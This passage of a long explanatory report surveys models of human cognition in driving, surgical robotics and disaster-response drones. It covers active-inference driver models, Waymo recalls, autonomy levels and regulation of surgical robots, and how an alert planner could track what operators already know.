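The same idea can explain how long drivers take to react. On this account, a driver reacts when accumulated surprise reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 units. If a car swerves sharply and produces 5 units of surprise a second, the driver reacts after 0.6 seconds. If it drifts across the line and produces 1.5 units a second, the driver takes 2 seconds. Research on braking consistently finds that people react faster when a situation becomes dangerous faster. The threshold model fits this finding, but a model with one fixed reaction time couldn't reproduce it.

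### Balancing progress against uncertainty

Reacting is only part of driving. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, model how drivers choose what to do when they can't see everything that matters. They use active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to make the future match what they prefer and expect. The simulated driver compares possible plans and chooses the one with the lowest expected free energy:

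G(plan) = −E[log P(o)] − E[D(beliefs after o, beliefs before o)].

Here o is what the driver would observe while following the plan, and E is the average over possible observations. P(o) is high for observations the driver prefers, such as travelling at the speed limit without a crash. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much an observation would change the driver's beliefs. A plan therefore scores well if it leads to outcomes the driver wants or provides useful information.

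Suppose a driver approaches a parked bus and thinks there is a 20% chance that a pedestrian is behind it. Seeing behind the bus would settle the question, and the expected change in belief is

−0.2 × log 0.2 − 0.8 × log 0.8 ≈ 0.5.

Suppose staying in the middle of the lane has a first term of 1.0 and gives no early view behind the bus, so G = 1.0. Moving left is less comfortable, with a first term of 1.3, but it lets the driver see behind the bus sooner, so G = 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. The driver moves left, which has the lower G. A driver who was certain that nobody was behind the bus would learn nothing by moving left, so G for that move would be 1.3 and the driver would stay in the middle.

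Engström and colleagues obtained the same pattern in simulation. A simulated driver that assumed a 20% chance of a pedestrian being there slowed down before the bus and sped up once the road was visibly clear. When the driver could also move sideways, it moved left and found out whether a pedestrian was there roughly a second earlier. A driver that was wrongly certain there was no pedestrian drove straight past the bus at close to the speed limit. These pedestrian simulations show that the theory can produce sensible behaviour, but the researchers did not compare them with recordings of real drivers.

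Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) did make such a comparison in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. They combined active inference with accumulated surprise and added further human limitations. Their simulated driver can't detect small changes in a distant car's speed and considers only a limited number of plans. It also expects other drivers to follow the rules until there is evidence that they won't.

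In this model, surprise measures how badly the current plan serves the driver's preferences, so an odd but harmless event doesn't cause a reaction. When enough surprise has built up, the driver looks for a new plan. In one simulation, when the car in front starts to brake, the driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive it, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

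The researchers adjusted the model by hand until it matched human behaviour in two scenarios, and then tried it unchanged on a third.

| Scenario | Human data | What the model reproduced | Where it differed or lacked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car in front brakes | Earlier studies of braking | Slower reactions with longer gaps, and harder braking in more urgent cases | Few detailed data on when people swerve |
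| An oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane | 21 or 22 drives for each of three versions | Which way people swerved, how often they crashed and their typical reaction times | Steered at least half a second late in one version |
| A car turns into the driver's lane without giving way (not used for fitting) | 26 drivers for each of two versions | Typical reaction times, mostly within 0.2 seconds, and which version caused more crashes | Slightly fewer crashes than people in the more dangerous version |

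The third scenario is the best evidence for the model, because the researchers could not adjust the model to fit it. It is still a small test, with human data from one simulator study in Canada and only one other vehicle.

Schumann and colleagues also removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. Without accumulated surprise, the simulated driver reacted much too fast in all three scenarios. Without the expectation that others will follow the rules, it avoided nearly every crash in the third scenario but was far too cautious in ordinary traffic. In one version of the oncoming-car scenario, the full model crashed 82% of the time, compared with 52% when it could consider ten times as many plans. Some changes therefore made the simulated driver safer in a test but a worse model of people.

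Removing the information term from the formula made little difference in any of the three scenarios, because a driver in an emergency can do little to learn more. The close match with human behaviour therefore supports the idea that drivers accumulate surprise and expect others to follow the rules, but it is much weaker evidence that they balance progress against uncertainty as the formula describes.

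### What Waymo's researchers want these models for

Most of the stated uses of these models are in testing self-driving cars. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular traffic simulators either control other vehicles with simple rules or replay recorded journeys. A replayed car can't respond when the self-driving car does something new. If the self-driving car brakes hard in the simulation, a realistic model of the driver behind it can help engineers estimate whether that driver would have stopped in time.

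Engineers can also use a model as a benchmark. To judge a self-driving car after a near miss, they can ask how quickly an attentive human would have reacted in the same situation. One earlier Waymo model represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Engström and colleagues also mention using such models in a self-driving car's software, but do not propose using them to communicate with anyone.

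These models of human cognition would need substantial changes to become the kind of partner that Das and colleagues describe. Schumann and colleagues assume that other road users don't react to the simulated driver, and they leave honking and flashing headlights for later work. The models represent what a driver expects of others, but not what others think the driver means. To show a pedestrian that it will stop, a car has to predict how the pedestrian will interpret its braking, much as a robot does when it uses legible motion.

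### When Waymo's cars misread people

In November 2026, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, and each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one concerned closed motorway lanes and the other police hand signals.

According to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on the recall notice, a car might stop for an officer's hand signal but not stay stopped, so it could enter a junction without permission. The recall applies to software from before 17 September 2026, and a software update fixed the fault before Waymo filed the notice.

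An officer's raised hand doesn't show how long to wait, but a human driver knows that the officer is managing the junction and will wave when it is time to go. Grice described this kind of inference. Failure to wait long enough led to a recall of Waymo cars in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a notice from the US road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and moved off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

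The closed lanes involved a different kind of misunderstanding. Rivers describes a Waymo car that met a rolling roadblock, in which police cars drive slowly to hold back traffic. The car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the hard shoulder. A day earlier, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction zone. Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California banned the cars from its motorways, and Waymo then stopped using motorways nationwide. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the cars remained in service on other roads.

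These incidents show that self-driving cars need to understand what people on the road are trying to do, but not that a cognitive model would have prevented the mistakes. A simple rule, such as staying still until an officer signals to go, might have been enough for the hand signals. The school bus report also mentions features that keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, so a conflict between rules may have contributed to that fault. A model of the officer's intentions would be more useful in ambiguous cases, such as when an officer's wave could be meant for the self-driving car or for the car in the next lane.

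The recalls are also weak evidence of how safe the cars are overall. Rivers reports Waymo's figure that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A car can avoid collisions very well and still misunderstand a police officer, because the two tasks require different kinds of prediction.

### Passengers and remote staff

Passengers in a driverless car don't have to be ready to drive, but the car still has to work out what they want and what it should refuse. Feng cites research in which people who negotiated with an automated car rated it favourably but tried to get around its refusal to speed. A passenger's satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether the car made the right decision. A model of the passenger's goals could help the car explain a refusal or suggest a faster route, provided the speed limit isn't negotiable.

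Remote staff are in a position more like the drone operator's, because they must divide limited attention among many machines. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

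If cars send 60 requests a minute and staff can answer only 40, 200 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes for an answer. A planner that modelled the staff's attention could put the most urgent requests first and shorten the questions. If it cut the average time per request by a third, staff could answer 60 a minute and the queue would stop growing.

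Waymo chose the more direct remedy of giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the number of questions to staff, whereas a model of the staff would help only with the questions that remain.

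## What could models of the surgical team do for surgical robots?

A surgeon who operates through a robot may watch one small part of the patient so closely that she misses something else. She usually sits at a console 2 to 5 metres from the patient and steers instruments that the robot holds inside the body. An assistant and a scrub nurse work at the bedside, and an anaesthetist monitors the patient's condition. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* warns that the surgeon may be slow to notice when the anaesthetic team reports that the patient is deteriorating.

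A machine that modelled this team would have to keep track of several people who see different things. The surgeon may know that a vessel is bleeding while the assistant with the suction tube doesn't, or the other way round.

### Talking across the operating room

Teams talk more during robotic operations than during ordinary keyhole surgery, partly because they can rely less on gestures and eye contact. According to the review *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, the most frequent communication problem is having to repeat information, which happens when the assistant and nurse can't hear the surgeon's directions or can't tell who they are for. Seeing the same picture seems to help people communicate nonverbally. Nonverbal interaction occurred 66% of the time between the surgeon and the assistant, who share the console's view, and 50% of the time between the assistant and the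 scrub nurse, who can see each other's faces.

Staff disagree about whether robots can make communication harder. In *A national cross-sectional analysis of stakeholder views*, 39% of 87 respondents agreed that they can and 51% disagreed, but 93% wanted the whole team to have specific training in communication.

In *The impact of a wireless audio system on communication*, Tsafrir, Janosek-Albright and colleagues (2020) compared 68 robotic operations in Michigan, done without wireless headsets, with the next 69, in which the teams wore them. After each operation, team members answered 14 questions, each scored out of 10. The average total rose from 101 to 113 with the headsets, and people reported hearing more clearly and repeating themselves less. But the surgeon's time at the console hardly changed (156 minutes without headsets and 152 with them), and neither did the number of patients with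 complications (six and five). Because the operations with headsets all came later, practice may explain some of the better ratings, and the trial was too small to detect a modest change in complications. Still, designers of a surgical assistant should expect that a team can find communication much better even when the operation itself doesn't improve.

Headsets help a surgical team hear each other but don't help them decide what to say, and surgeons leave a lot unsaid. *Generating Natural-Language Surgical Feedback* (2025) draws on 4,210 lines of feedback to trainee surgeons, of which only 8% mentioned an instrument, 12% a tissue and 21% an action. Much of this feedback is underspecified and presumably works because trainer and trainee are looking at the same thing. In *Teaching and learning robotic surgery at the dual console*, a study of surgeons and trainees at linked consoles, the lead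 surgeon said, "The ideal surgery is wordless." But the researchers also found that announcing an action before performing it was useful. A robot that moved by itself would have to judge which of its movements the team already expected.

### How much surgical robots do by themselves

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classifies 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2023.

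| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the particular patient, which the surgeon reviews | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Does a whole procedure with little human help | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without a human | 0 |

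The three Level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and extract hair follicles. Researchers define the levels differently, though. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4, because the machine removes tissue by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. A claim that a robot has reached a certain level therefore means little unless the scale is named.

*Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, September 2026) reported that surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals. So with most robots now in use, the team doesn't have to guess what the machine will do next. Until a robot chooses its own movements, a model of the team would be more useful in software that warns or advises them than in the robot itself.

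### A robot that works from written instructions

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, July 2025) describes one robot that does so. The robot successfully performed the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, outside the animals' bodies. None of them had been in its training data.

SRT-H, short for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, has two layers. Every three seconds, the upper layer takes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body, and produces three things:

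- a task instruction, such as "grab gallbladder"
- a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me"
- a flag that determines which of the two the lower layer receives

The lower layer combines the chosen instruction with camera images to produce about two seconds of movement. If the gripper misses the gallbladder, the flag switches to the corrective instruction until the robot is back in a good position. According to the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), the team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations. In some, a person deliberately put the robot in a bad position and then showed it how to recover.

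Because the two layers communicate in ordinary language, a surgeon can step in with her own instruction. The Robot Report gives the example "move the left arm a bit to the left" and reports that the robot learns from such feedback.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, reports that the upper layer predicted the next task correctly 97% of the time and the need for a correction 95% of the time, but chose the right one of 18 kinds of correction only 70% of the time. The robot still finished every operation, so it could evidently recover from a poor correction. In a preliminary comparison, it was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon. It also paused for people to load clips and change tools, help that Kim and colleagues don't count when they say it operated "without human intervention".

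Eight successes are also too few to show a high success rate. If the true rate were 69%, eight successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. And an organ on a bench doesn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing.

SRT-H represents what the surgeon says but not what she believes. Its upper layer works from images alone, and a spoken correction changes only what the robot does. If a surgeon mistakes the artery for the duct and tells the robot to move towards it, the robot can follow the instruction but has no way to represent her mistake, so it can't choose a warning that would correct her.

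The written instructions could still help a team. If a screen showed "place second clip on left tube" before the robot moved, the surgeon could object in time. But the upper layer writes its instructions for another neural network, and it would use the same words whether or not the surgeon was expecting the clip.

### From bench to live animals

Other teams have since reported robots that operate on live animals. The Chinese University of Hong Kong announced a system that held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels (CUHK, 2025). In December 2025, MicroPort MedBot reported a gallbladder operation on a live pig. Firstpost writes that the robot got 88% of the steps right the first time and then corrected the rest, but Quast, in *No Hands on Deck*, notes that no peer-reviewed paper had followed. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes humanoid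 robots that removed gallbladders from two live pigs. This was a different kind of advance, because a senior surgeon steered the operating robot from a console.

In the most informative of these experiments for teamwork, Yee, Oh and colleagues trained a two-armed robot on 849 recordings of a surgeon removing the appendix from live rabbits (*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, 2026). In tests on four other rabbits, the robot completed three operations, taking between 15 and 34 seconds from the first approach to the final cut. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped an arm before the learned program could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

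The robot needed to know which of four phases the operation had reached: approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, or cutting. Yee and colleagues had built a program to identify the phase from the video, but during the live operations it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The surgeon therefore pressed a key to tell the robot the phase.

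In the team's earlier simulations, a robot given the correct phase lifted the appendix, reached the right place and closed its instrument on the tissue in 81% of attempts, compared with 25% when it used the program's estimate of the phase. A model of what the surgeon expects next would also need the correct phase, because a movement that is expected in one phase can be alarming in another. It may be better to have someone indicate the phase with a key press than to have a program infer it.

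Memory is also missing. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) describes a robot that moves the endoscope in response to spoken instructions. In ten runs, it always succeeded at focusing, giving an overview and stopping. It found and followed the tip of an instrument 80% of the time, and levelled the picture only 50% of the time. The system uses only the current image and keeps no record of earlier ones, so it could not tell whether a vessel had ever been in the surgeon's view.

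### Estimating the surgeon's intention and strain

Research on interpreting surgeons' behavior has mostly aimed to predict or assist their movements. *Recognition and Prediction of Surgical Gestures and Trajectories Using Transformer Models* (2022) concerns what a surgeon's hands are doing and where they will go next, and *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (2025) applies estimates of intent to suturing with a two-armed robot. Predicting that a surgeon is about to pass the needle can help guide the robot's arm, but it doesn't show whether she has noticed bleeding beside the needle.

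A robot can also respond to a surgeon without estimating her beliefs. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026) presents a robot that grasps and stretches the bowel while a surgeon works beside it, including in live pigs. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the robot show its own instrument first, then the surgeon's instrument, then the stretched bowel. The position of the surgeon's instrument apparently gave the robot enough information about her for this task.

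A surgeon's gaze can replace some spoken requests. *An eye-tracking based robotic scrub nurse* reports that surgeons spoke significantly less to the human scrub nurse when a robot guided by their gaze also delivered instruments. Most of the reduction was in requests and commands, while social conversation didn't change significantly. Fewer spoken requests save effort, but they may also make the operation harder for the nurse to follow. The system treats gaze as a request and doesn't use it to infer what the surgeon has understood.

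Researchers have also tried to detect stress from surgeons' movements during training, and to use touch signals to correct anxious movements on the da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot. That comes closer to adapting a message to the person's state. However, no published study appears to have tested a machine that used an estimate of a surgeon's workload, attention or intention to change its messages during an operation on a patient. No trial appears to have tested a surgical robot that models what the team believes, either.

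### A bleeding alert for two surgeons

Suppose a small vessel starts to bleed at the left edge of the picture, behind the grasper. The assistant can stay silent, say "bleeding", or say "bleeding on the left, behind the grasper". The short alert causes 0.3 units of distraction and the full one causes 1. If the surgeon doesn't find the source quickly, the harm is 20 units.

A surgeon who has seen the vessel needs no help to find it. One who hasn't will find it quickly half the time after the short alert and 95% of the time after the full one, but won't find it quickly if the assistant stays silent. The expected cost of each choice is

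cost of speaking + 20 × P(she hasn't seen it) × P(she doesn't find it after the message).

| Chance that she has seen it | Silence | "Bleeding" | Full alert | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.01 | Silence |
| 95% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.05 | "Bleeding" |
| 10% | 18.00 | 9.30 | 1.90 | Full alert |

With these invented numbers, the full alert is best whenever there is more than about an 8% chance that she hasn't seen the vessel. In the earlier eye-tracker example, even after the tracker recorded a look, there was a 30% chance that the person hadn't understood the reading. A surgical assistant with evidence that weak should give the full alert.

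What the rest of the team knows also matters. If the surgeon has seen the vessel but the bedside assistant hasn't, the most useful message may be "suction, left side", addressed to the assistant. A system that modelled only the surgeon would not send that message.

### Too many alarms

Hospitals already struggle with alarm fatigue, in which staff respond less to alarms because so many are false or unimportant. Leaving out alerts about what the surgeon already knows seems likely to help, but how much depends on the detector.

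Suppose a system checks for bleeding once a minute for 1,000 minutes, and a vessel is bleeding in 20 of them. The system detects the bleeding in 19 of those minutes and gives false alarms in 49 (5%) of the other 980. If the surgeon has already noticed the bleeding in 15 of the 19, only 4 of the 68 alerts (6%) are both correct and new to her. Suppressing the 15 alerts about bleeding she has noticed raises that share to 8%.

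With a better detector that gave only 5 false alarms, the same model of the surgeon would raise the useful share from 17% to 44%. A hospital with a poor detector should improve the detector first.

### What regulators would require

The FDA regulates surgical robots as Class II, or moderate-risk, devices. Lee and colleagues found that 44 of the 49 robots went through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The other five used the De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical test data. Robots at Levels 4 and 5 might instead need premarket approval, the strictest route, though this is speculation.

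Rule 11 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in Class IIa or higher. If those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in Class III, the highest class. A bleeding alert could plausibly be Class III.

Levels of autonomy are a poor guide to the risk of such an alert. The international technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises, describes autonomy by four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. An assistant that only speaks never executes a movement, but it could do as much harm by failing to report a bleeding vessel as a robot could by cutting one.

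A model that adapted to each surgeon would also keep changing after the regulator had cleared it. SAGES, a society of American gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, points to new FDA guidance on predetermined changes, which lets makers describe planned software updates in advance. The maker would have to specify how far the model could adapt and how to check that its alerts remained safe.

Lee and colleagues explain that current Level 2 and 3 robots limit risk by having the surgeon review the robot's plan and decide what it should do. This safeguard doesn't work for an assistant that decides what not to tell the surgeon, because she can't review a warning she never received.

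## What could such models do for drones in disaster response?

Fire services mostly use drones as flying cameras. A pilot at the scene flies one drone, and the incident commander looks at the pictures. The fire service in Edmonton, Canada, began with one drone and one pilot in 2023 and now has drones available around the clock in all six of its districts, CTV News reports. Its crews use thermal cameras to see through smoke and steam, and follow water rescues from above. In England, Tyne and Wear Fire and Rescue Service gives commanders live thermal images to help them find casualties and decide which areas are unsafe for firefighters.

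People still have to work out what matters in a drone's images. London's fire brigade bought drones after the Grenfell Tower fire, where firefighters had struggled to keep an overview. But *Aerial Assistance System for Automated Firefighting during Turntable Ladder Operations* (2025) points out that directing water from a ladder using these images is still difficult. It presents a handheld display that adds the location of the fire, the direction of the nozzle and the predicted path of the water.

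The earlier examples have one person supervising several drones, which is probably still rare in civilian emergencies. *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety Emergency* (2022) covers 114 incidents, including searches and fires, and finds that a single aircraft often needs several people to run it. According to *GURU* (2026), current US rules for small civilian drones require a person to have a waiver to fly, command or act as observer for more than one at a time.

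Wildfire agencies have another reason to be cautious, because even a small drone can severely damage a crewed aircraft, according to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025). During the Los Angeles wildfires, an unauthorised drone hit a Canadian firefighting plane and grounded it, as Asgary describes in *The use of drones during wildfires can disrupt response operations*. An assistant for wildfire crews would therefore have to consider what both the drone operator and the pilots overhead know.

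### What responders say they need

The firefighters Khan and Neustaedter interviewed in 2019 wanted the drone to circle the scene counterclockwise, starting from the address side of the building, and to film from heights between about 10 and 200 metres. They also wanted to be able to request particular views. With a shared routine, an assistant would have less to say, since a commander who knows the route only needs to hear about departures from it.

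Emergency callers liked the idea of talking with firefighters through the drone. The firefighters thought this could overload them and expected to use it rarely, but still wanted the option. Another concern was that firefighters might neglect their own assessment of a scene if a drone did most of the work.

Later research moved from video clips to field trials. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) presents a drone system that firefighters can interact with through sound, lights and a screen, and draws on interviews from two field trials. Sound and lights reach everyone nearby, so a message meant for one crew could confuse another. DroneWorld could not reveal such misunderstandings because each participant was the only listener.

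Jane Cleland-Huang's research group in the United States has worked on DroneResponse, a system in which several semi-autonomous drones help with search and rescue. *The Next Generation of Human-Drone Partnerships* (Agrawal, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) describes how the group designed it with emergency responders. The group has also looked at how to explain what a drone is doing. In an example from *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* (2020), a drone flies lower and slower because visibility is poor. An operator who doesn't know this might think something is wrong, so the interface shows conditions likely to affect the drones, such as high winds or prohibited airspace. The paper also stresses that people in different roles need different information.

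*The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) gives the example of a drone that becomes unstable in strong wind at high altitude and hands control to a person. The drone's sensors have detected the wind, but it may not be obvious from the video. A model of the operator could help by predicting which causes the operator can already see and which the drone's request has to mention.

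*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes three ways for DroneResponse to decide whether to drop a flotation device to someone in the water. The drone can wait for an order, or it can decide for itself and let a person cancel the drop. In the most ambitious version, the drone and the responder decide together, based on a shared set of beliefs about the mission. This version comes closest to what Das and colleagues propose, since the drone would need to tell when the responder's beliefs differ from its own data.

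In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), the group tested whether explanations help by showing people videos of drone missions and then asking them what was happening. Online participants each watched one of five videos, and domain experts watched all five. This measures understanding directly, but participants watched the missions without having to run them.

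Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, draw on design work with Danish and Spanish emergency services and with security staff at a power plant. These practitioners want drones that work without constant attention but can still be understood and overruled. Merritt and colleagues also warn about attention tunnelling, in which a strong alert helps someone deal with one problem but makes them lose sight of the rest. For drones that patrol a site for days, they say that staff taking over a shift need to know what the system has been doing, why anything unusual happened and what is still unresolved. This is a position paper, so it reports their judgement from this work and does not measure how often these problems occur.

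### How many drones can one person supervise?

The answer depends mostly on how much attention each drone needs. In its simplest form, a measure called fan-out estimates the limit as

number of drones = activity time / interaction time.

Activity time is how long a drone can work usefully after an instruction, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to give that instruction. Dividing activity time by interaction time estimates how many drones one person can manage. If a drone can search for 120 seconds after 20 seconds of attention, one person can manage about six. An assistant that reduced the interaction to 15 seconds would raise this to eight. But the formula assumes that the drones need help at different times. If the wind picks up, they may all need help at once.

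Experiments have produced very different limits on how many drones an operator can handle. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which operators with demanding control tasks could work effectively with two drones, while even experienced operators had difficulty with three. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found a higher limit when the drones did more for themselves. Six professional pilots wore headsets that showed a miniature 3D model of a building site, and supervised up to 15 simulated drones as they inspected it. The pilots maintained good situation awareness with five to ten drones. With more, they stopped trying to follow the whole fleet and mostly reacted to problems.

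This could be a problem for an assistant that relies on short alerts. Such alerts could save more time as the number of drones grows, but an operator who only reacts to problems may have few up-to-date expectations for filling in what a message like "battery low" leaves out.

An early version of Xu and colleagues' display automatically centred on the selected drone, zoomed in and followed it. Pilots could take control faster, but they said the automatic view change disrupted their awareness of the wider mission, so the researchers made the transition gentler.

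The largest numbers of vehicles per operator come from military research. One team in a programme run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, designed a system for one operator and up to 250 vehicles. The team brought 183 vehicles, 139 of them aircraft, to the final exercise, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). *GURU* reports that in the programme's field studies one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but that the person's workload repeatedly exceeded an overload threshold.

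The number of drones is also a poor measure of workload when it changes during a task. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), adding a few drones left people's workload the same or lower, while removing a few tended to raise it. This pattern disappeared with larger changes, but large increases seemed to make people less accurate. The number of drones changes during a long incident as batteries run down, so an assistant that estimated workload from the current number alone could easily be wrong.

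Barr and colleagues tested an assistant that advises drone operators what to do next, suggesting up to three actions at a time. In 20-minute sessions, participants supervised six simulated drones searching a town for missing people. The drones' software can mistake rocks and branches for people, so participants had to check each possible sighting. The researchers trained the assistant on about 1,000 artificial missions, which they produced by varying recordings of earlier operators in simulation. The recordings included how long operators took over each action and how often they judged sightings correctly.

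With this advice, participants found 20% more targets and their drones searched 26.2% more of the area. They adjusted the search settings 6.75 times on average, compared with 2.25 times without advice. Their workload scores were about the same (57.5 with advice and 58.9 without).

These results are encouraging for modelling the operator, but most of the participants were technology workers or computer science students. The assistant modelled how well operators performed, not what they believed, so it could not detect whether they already knew what it was suggesting. In a preliminary version, its advice appeared in a separate tab from the drones' alerts, and operators often missed important messages because they felt pressure to deal with the alerts. The researchers then moved both into one list.

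### The Saarland project

The pragmatic planner is part of a larger project at Saarland University on interfaces for places such as drone control centres. The German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded the project since 2023, according to DFG's *Cooperative User Interfaces as Rational Agents*. The project treats the interface and the operator as two rational agents that share a communication goal and each act on what they know. The interface tries to direct the operator's attention to information they might otherwise miss. Center for Perspicuous Computing's *E6* explains that the interface should decide what to communicate and which channels to use, such as speech or a visual signal.

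Two parts of this plan exist as separate prototypes. The pragmatic planner chooses spoken alerts, and the program by Klößner and colleagues chooses which readings to highlight. If they were combined, the interface could say "battery" while highlighting drone 3's battery reading, and the highlight would show which drone was meant without lengthening the spoken alert.

Assuming that the operator and the commander share a goal is a simplification. The operator may want to know about every drone fault, while the commander wants a drone to stay over a trapped family even if its battery is failing. An interface designed only to keep the operator aware of faults could interrupt at the wrong moment.

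Center for Perspicuous Computing's *E2* describes a related project on what happens when an operator has to take control in a critical situation. Its researchers aim to explain relevant past events and the foreseeable future as well as the current state. Such explanations could help people keep an overall picture of the situation, which the planner did not improve in DroneWorld. The researchers also plan to build a physical laboratory that represents a control centre for several drones.

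### From 17 seconds to a whole incident

DroneWorld deliberately left out most of what makes an emergency confusing.

| | In DroneWorld | At a real incident |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 17.25 seconds | Hours, often with changes of staff |
| Source of expectations | A scripted briefing | Radio calls, screens, conversations and experience |
| Listeners | One | A commander, drone staff and several crews |
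| The assistant's data | Always correct | Out of date when a link fails |
| Possible problems | 24 readings with known limits | Also collapses, missing people and changes of plan |

The trade-off between completeness and speaking time would also apply to drones, and it might matter more on a radio channel that several crews share. A fixed list of alerts could still cover drone faults such as low batteries, but not everything else that might happen at a fire. Designers could keep the formula for updating beliefs if they used a separate estimate for each person and allowed old knowledge to fade.

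The DroneWorld planner searched seven steps and already knew what would happen in each. An hour contains 1,600 steps of that length, so a field version would have to forecast the next half minute or so, choose an alert and then plan again.

The hardest part would be keeping track of who knows what. With 24 readings and five people, the system would need 120 estimates to cover what each person believes, and another 480 if it also covered what each person thinks each of the others believes. Most of these estimates wouldn't matter, but a commander who wrongly thinks a crew has heard about a weak roof may not repeat the warning.

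Some of the necessary records may soon exist. Merritt and colleagues have built a prototype in which language models turn spoken or written commands into drone tasks for the operator to approve, and the system stores a summary after each command. This log could show what the operator had asked for and been told, but it wouldn't include an order shouted across a car park. Video sharing has a similar limit. FirstNet, the US public-safety network, describes a fire district that streamed drone video to four locations during a large fireworks show. People at all four could see the same pictures but may not have noticed the same things.

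Radio failures would make the estimates even less certain. One underground robotics team designed its drones on the assumption that they would lose contact beyond line of sight. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes how the team packed a radio into a foam exercise roller and rolled it down a passage to extend coverage. When contact fails, the assistant loses track of the drones as well as the people. It should then say how old its last reading is, for example that drone 3's battery was at 40% six minutes ago.

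Silence from a crew is also ambiguous. Suppose each radio transmission gets through 70% of the time, and a crew always confirms an alert that it hears. If no confirmation arrives, the probability that the crew heard the alert is

(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.21 / 0.51 ≈ 41%.

The assistant should therefore take into account that the alert was sent, without assuming that the crew knows about it. If the danger is urgent, it should repeat the full message.

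### What a field trial would measure

Training exercises would be the best place to start because the organisers can script the problems and know when each one begins. A trial could compare the pragmatic planner with the full-report baseline and with a third assistant, not included in DroneWorld, that leaves out what people already know but never shortens an alert.

Merritt and colleagues recommend measuring situation awareness, attention tunnelling, whether people trust the system to the right degree, and the effort of coordination, as well as success at the task. For these assistants, that could mean recording:

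- how long it takes for the right person to act on each problem, and how many problems nobody acts on
- how often someone attends to the wrong drone or the wrong crew responds
- how much radio time the assistant uses, and how often people ask it to repeat something
- what people believe at set moments, compared with the assistant's estimates
- what a replacement operator knows just after a handover
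- which other problems people miss while they deal with an alert

In DroneWorld, the planner raised the share of problems that people caught from 78.5% to 85.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the same difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 430 problems per assistant. With ten problems in each exercise, that means 43 exercises per assistant, or more if crews that miss one problem also tend to miss others.

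The difference was larger when DroneWorld participants had little advance knowledge (86.0% compared with 74.5%). Detecting a difference of that size would take about 185 problems, or 19 exercises, per assistant. Relief crews who join an exercise halfway through know little about what has happened, so it would make sense to begin with them.

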